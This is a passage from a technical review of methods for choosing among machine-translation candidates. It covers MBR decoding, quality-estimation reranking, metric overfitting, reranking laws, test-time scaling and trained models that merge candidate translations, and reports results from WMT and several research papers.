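| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference over all pairs and helped only slightly among strong systems. Versions using only reference-based metrics as inputs did better, reaching 0.8512 over all pairs with the same training translations. COMET matched the judges better than MetricX did, even though COMET had been used to choose the translations, so switching to another metric would not have helped here.

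The 2025 competition had the same difficulty. Its organisers first published a ranking based only on automatic scores, and Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that it may favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. The organisers had added two large language models as judges to reduce this bias, but some teams had already trained their systems on the same kind of judgement. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first with the best scores on all three learned metrics, while both judges scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher, though it ranked eighth. Either overfitting or the judges' biases could explain this difference.

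Professional annotators then evaluated the competition's translations, mostly by marking error spans, but with MQM for two language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025). Human evaluation could not remove the bias entirely, because the organisers had used the automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge, typically 18 per language pair. The remaining systems kept their automatic ranking. Microsoft's earlier filtering by BLEU carried the same risk.

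### Removing noise from the comparisons

In September 2026, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proposed a remedy that needs only one metric. The scores that MBR decoding averages form a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each stand-in reference. Their method, SVD-MBR, cleans this table before picking the winner:

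1. It standardises all the scores, using a single mean and standard deviation for the whole table.
2. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest.
3. The method keeps only the strongest one, two or three patterns, rebuilds the table from them, and picks the candidate with the highest row average.

With a single pattern, this amounts to replacing the plain average with one that gives more weight to stand-in references that fit the main pattern. The assumption is that the strongest patterns reflect real agreement about quality and the weaker ones are noise. The first pattern explained 76.5% of the variance with COMET as the utility and 48.4% with BLEU.

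The researchers tested the method on English–German with a fairly small translation model, using 256 candidates per sentence and the same number of stand-in references. These are the results with BLEURT and COMET as utilities:

| Utility and method | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, ordinary MBR | 21.79 | 61.12 | 77.15 | 75.31 |
| BLEURT, one pattern kept | 22.35 | 60.11 | 77.27 | 75.47 |
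| COMET, ordinary MBR | 22.67 | 57.10 | 83.12 | 78.95 |
| COMET, two patterns kept | 22.62 | 57.23 | 83.29 | 79.07 |

With BLEURT, the method seems to have reduced overfitting, because the score used for selection fell by about one point and the others rose slightly. With COMET, the score used for selection rose too, so it is less clear that the method reduced any overfitting. The changes are also tiny compared with the 8 points that ordinary MBR decoding had added to the COMET score. With BLEU as the utility, cleaning the table did not help.

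A consistent bias might also remain after the cleaning. If a metric overrates a fluent mistranslation against nearly every stand-in reference, that error can be part of the strongest pattern, and SVD-MBR would keep it. Soetedjo and colleagues used only automatic metrics, so nobody has yet shown that people prefer the translations their method selects.

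## The 2023 study: combining several translations from a large language model

By 2023, general-purpose chatbots could translate well without being trained specifically for translation. In *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023) tested whether choosing among candidates would improve their translations too. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two open models, LLaMA and Alpaca. LLaMA, from Meta, was not trained to follow instructions. Alpaca was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions with answers. Most experiments used the 7-billion-parameter versions of both. All three models are now several generations old, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores.

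The test data came from the 2022 WMT competition and covered translation between English and German, Russian, Czech and Ukrainian, in both directions. The models produced up to 50 candidates per sentence. The researchers used CometKiwi, a successor to COMET-QE, for fixed reranking and COMET-22, a newer version of COMET, for MBR decoding. The baseline was greedy search.

They controlled the variety of the candidates mainly through the sampling temperature t. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, each word's probability is raised to the power 1/t and the results are rescaled to sum to one, so a low temperature favours likely words. In the *Chove muito* example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of starting with "Fish" from 3% to about 0.2%. The paper calls samples at temperature 1 "unbiased", because averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of the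 utility expected under the model. Its "biased" samples combine a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. (One sentence in the paper has these two labels reversed.)

### Results with ChatGPT

MBR decoding with 50 unbiased samples beat greedy search in all eight directions, on both COMET and BLEURT:

| Direction | COMET, greedy | COMET, MBR | BLEURT, greedy | BLEURT, MBR | Tokens, relative to greedy |
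|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 87.01 | 88.25 | 77.15 | 78.14 | 19 |
| English–Russian | 87.77 | 89.64 | 75.61 | 77.04 | 24 |
| English–Czech | 90.04 | 92.21 | 80.98 | 82.66 | 23 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.66 | 90.31 | 76.08 | 78.03 | 27 |
| German–English | 85.45 | 86.03 | 74.50 | 74.80 | 13 |
| Russian–English | 85.99 | 86.60 | 77.92 | 78.39 | 12 |
| Czech–English | 87.13 | 87.79 | 77.42 | 77.73 | 13 |
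| Ukrainian–English | 85.63 | 86.28 | 76.50 | 76.87 | 11 |

The gains were much smaller for translation into English. Generating 50 candidates used fewer than 50 times as many tokens as generating one, because the prompt counts only once. Smaller sets gave more improvement per token. For translation out of English, 5 candidates achieved about 60% of the COMET gain from 50 candidates with 3 times the tokens of a single candidate, and 20 candidates achieved almost 90% with 8 to 11 times the tokens.

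In the 2022 study, plain sampling usually produced candidates too poor to be useful. ChatGPT's plain samples were much better, with a single sample scoring only 0.3 to 1.0 COMET points below greedy search.

Four differently worded prompts gave translations of similar quality, and mixing their outputs was no better than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. Asking for several translations in a single answer lowered quality. For English to German, the last translation scored about 3 COMET points lower than the first.

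### Asking the model to choose or rewrite

Reranking and MBR decoding both need a separate quality metric. Farinhas and colleagues also tried two methods that rely only on ChatGPT. For ChooseBest, they presented the candidates as a multiple-choice question and asked the model to pick the best one. For GenerateBest, they asked it for the best possible translation based on the candidates, so it could copy one of them or write something new.

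With five candidates, ChooseBest beat greedy search on COMET in only two of the eight directions. GenerateBest beat it in three, two of them by 0.01 points. Both methods used 4 to 7 times as many tokens as greedy search. They also used more than reranking or MBR decoding with the same candidates, because they put every candidate into a second prompt. The researchers therefore did not test larger sets.

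For English to German, the oracle, which chose from the same five candidates by COMET score, reached 88.85 on COMET, against 87.15 for ChooseBest and 87.16 for GenerateBest. Choosing by COMET somewhat inflates the oracle's lead, but better candidates were available, and ChatGPT was evidently poor at judging its own translations.

### Temperature and diversity

Temperature mattered far more with the open models. For English to Czech, MBR decoding on unbiased samples scored 72.02 on COMET with LLaMA and 81.09 with Alpaca. On biased samples, the scores were 82.87 and 84.82, so most of the gap between the two models disappeared.

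To explain this, the researchers measured how much the candidates for a sentence differed in meaning:

diversity = 1 − [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ u(yⱼ, yᵢ), summing over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here N is the number of candidates and u is the utility, in this case COMET. If three candidates have pairwise utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4. MBR decoding already computes these comparisons, so the measure requires no extra computation.

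For English to German, raising the temperature increased diversity in both models, but more quickly in LLaMA. The gap in diversity widened between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, where LLaMA's final translations also fell behind Alpaca's. Both models reached their best COMET score at a diversity of about 0.25, but at different temperatures. Instruction tuning had made Alpaca less sensitive to temperature, so a suitable value was easier to find.

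A diversity of 0.25 may not be a good target for other models, because the formula counts different mistakes as diversity in the same way as different good wordings. Some of LLaMA's extra diversity was probably bad output.

### Wrong languages and hallucinations

LLaMA often answered in the wrong language, usually English. With beam search, 43.4% of its English-to-Russian outputs were not in Russian, compared with 25.0% for greedy search. Reranking and MBR decoding removed most of these failures.

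The researchers also tested for hallucinations, meaning output that has little to do with the source. They made small changes to the English–Czech and English–Ukrainian sources, such as misspelling a word or adding a common word at the start. A hallucination was a case in which every method's translation of the original sentence scored above 9 BLEU, but the translation of the altered sentence scored below 3. The table gives both kinds of failure as percentages, using biased samples for reranking and MBR decoding:

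| Failure | LLaMA greedy | LLaMA reranking | LLaMA MBR | Alpaca greedy | Alpaca reranking | Alpaca MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in German | 11.2 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Not in Russian | 25.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Not in Czech | 21.5 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Not in Ukrainian | 31.6 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Hallucination, Czech | 10.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
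| Hallucination, Ukrainian | 21.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The two measures may overlap, because an answer in the wrong language would also score very low on BLEU. The one exception to the general improvement was Alpaca on Ukrainian, where reranking raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 13.6% to 17.1%. CometKiwi evidently scored some of those outputs above correct Ukrainian ones.

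### How far the scores can be trusted

The study had no human evaluation, which the researchers attribute to cost and time. They used COMET-22 both to select translations in MBR decoding and to evaluate them, so BLEURT is the better guide. BLEURT scores still improved over greedy search, but the method with the highest BLEURT score often differed from the one with the highest COMET score. When LLaMA and Alpaca translated out of English using biased samples, reranking had higher BLEURT scores than MBR decoding in seven of eight cases, while MBR decoding had higher COMET scores in all eight.

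For a larger LLaMA, with 30 billion parameters, the measured gain from MBR decoding depended heavily on the metric. Out of English, its greedy translations scored 5.4 to 7.9 COMET points below ChatGPT's. MBR decoding with 50 candidates closed at least 90% of that gap, but only 55% to 61% of the gap on BLEURT, where LLaMA remained more than 3 points behind in every direction.

### How many candidates are enough

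In *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024), Farinhas, Li and Martins approach this question mathematically. They compare the problem to sending a message over a noisy line, where repeating the message makes it more likely that one copy arrives intact. In their model, each candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the system fails if it returns an unacceptable one.

Suppose each of N candidates is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the others. A perfect ranker fails only if all of them are unacceptable:

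failure = εᴺ

With an error rate of 30% and five candidates, this is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Real rankers make mistakes. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, the chance of picking a candidate falls by a constant factor q with each step down the true ranking. With q = 0.5 and five candidates, the ranker picks the best one 52% of the time, the second best 26%, and so on down to 3% for the worst. The failure rate is:

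failure = ([q(1 − ε) + ε]ᴺ − qᴺ) / (1 − qᴺ)

For the same error rate and number of candidates, this gives (0.65⁵ − 0.5⁵) / (1 − 0.5⁵), or 8.8%.

Nor are real candidates independent. They come from the same model, and a sentence that defeats it once will probably defeat it again. To represent this, the researchers give each sentence its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average error rate is α / (α + β), and a perfect ranker fails at this rate:

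failure = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the average error rate is still 30%, but the failure rate with five candidates is 10.6%.

The failure rates in the last two cases start out similar and then diverge. With 50 candidates, the Mallows ranker with independent candidates fails less than once in a billion sentences, while the perfect ranker with dependent candidates still fails on 2.2%. In the dependent case, each halving of the failure rate takes roughly 2.7 times as many candidates. More candidates help little with sentences the model can hardly translate.

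Even with independent candidates, a ranker only somewhat better than chance may never eliminate errors. If its probability of picking a candidate falls in equal steps from the best to the worst, the failure rate levels off at ε², or 9% in this example.

The researchers fitted a version of their model to translations of COVID-19 texts from English into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, using 50 candidates per sentence from TowerInstruct 13B. The fit was reasonable but imperfect. The fitted values imply that a single candidate fails about 18% of the time, and that a perfect ranker choosing from 50 candidates would still fail on about 3% of sentences.

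MBR decoding had a lower failure rate than reranking in this test, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers counted a translation as a failure if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, the metric that MBR decoding was optimising. They used this measure because they could not afford human ratings for every candidate. The test therefore shows how quickly low COMET scores become rare, but serious mistakes may become rare at a different rate.

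### From 50 candidates to 1,024

Researchers now call this approach test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer instead of using a larger model. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, generated up to 1,024 candidates with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and chose among them with CometKiwi. Unlike the 2023 study, theirs included human ratings. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese segments per system from 0 to 100:

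| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 |

The human reference scored 73.49. The gains from using 1,024 candidates instead of one are large, but the single candidate was a random sample at temperature 1, not a greedy translation, so part of the improvement may only offset the harm done by sampling. The annotators rated no outputs for candidate counts between 1 and 1,024, so their scores cannot show where the gains level off.

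For English to Icelandic, chrF++ fell sharply as the number of candidates grew for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics kept rising. The models had started mixing Chinese into their output, and CometKiwi gave this output high scores. In one example, the score rose from 0.30 for a single candidate to 0.80 for the best of 1,024, which was almost entirely in Chinese. In 2023, CometKiwi had mostly filtered out translations in the wrong language, but Alpaca's Ukrainian results had already shown that it could fail.

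Larger models generally gave better quality for the same amount of computation. But with 8 to 16 candidates, the 14-billion-parameter model matched a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model on several learned metrics, using slightly less computation and much less memory.

In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) translated every sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model, then used a 70-billion-parameter model to retranslate those with the lowest quality estimation scores. This gave better MetricX scores with less computation than reranking up to nine candidates from the small model. For English to Spanish and Japanese, human ratings of the combined system did not differ significantly from those of the large model alone when the large model handled only 30% to 50% of sentences. Only one translator rated each language pair.

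### Letting the model see its earlier attempts

The model generated each candidate in these experiments without access to the others. In 2023, Farinhas and his co-authors did not test showing a model its previous translations, which they left for future work. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, which they call parallel and sequential sampling. In the sequential version, they repeatedly told the model, "Please translate again for a better version." They used up to 30 attempts and chose among them with a larger version of CometKiwi.

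With Qwen3-32B, a second attempt raised the average COMET score from 81.33 to 82.11 even without a selector, but a third added almost nothing. With 30 attempts and a selector, parallel sampling scored slightly higher than sequential sampling on COMET (83.47 against 83.28) but did worse on MetricX.

Native speakers then compared the selected translations in five languages. These are the numbers of times they judged each one better:

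| Quality | Parallel better | Sequential better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 119 | 88 |
| Fluency | 22 | 60 |
| Style | 74 | 98 |

Sequential sampling produced translations that were smoother but less faithful to the source. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source loses influence as the conversation gets longer. But where the annotators marked the difference in accuracy as major, they favoured sequential sampling 40 times and parallel sampling 30 times.

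Showing the model only its first and most recent translations reduced repetition and raised the COMET score to 83.72, higher than the score for parallel sampling. The annotators did not rate this version, so it is unclear whether it also restores accuracy.

### Training a model to merge candidates

*Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) points out that reranking and MBR decoding can never return anything better than the best candidate. Merging candidates could produce a better translation by taking a correct term from one and a better sentence structure from another. GenerateBest was an early attempt at this, but it used ChatGPT, which had no specific training for the task.

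Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes Hunyuan-MT-Chimera-7B, a model that receives the source text and six translations from a base model, Hunyuan-MT-7B, and writes a new translation. Tencent trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces different outputs and learns to favour those with high scores. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL and a large language model, with a penalty for repetition.

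On WMT24++, a test set for translation from English into many languages, merging raised the XCOMET-XXL score from 0.8585 to 0.8787. The smaller rise on CometKiwi, from 0.8061 to 0.8129, is probably more informative because the model had trained on XCOMET-XXL, though the two metrics are related. The comparison is with the base model's own translation, so it does not show whether merging beats picking the best of the six.

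*HERIT* (2026) made that comparison for Korean historical texts written in Chinese characters and found that merging all the candidates worked better than choosing one. In one example, several candidates had "white falcon" and a minority had the historically accurate "white goshawk". The merged translation used "white goshawk", whereas MBR decoding would tend to favour the more common term.

Merging can also produce a translation that is worse than the best candidate. *Faster Machine Translation Ensembling with Reinforcement Learning and Competitive Correction* (2025) describes an experiment in which a merging model was given several copies of the human reference. When the researchers replaced all but one copy with the best machine translations available, the output's BLEU score fell by more than 17 points.
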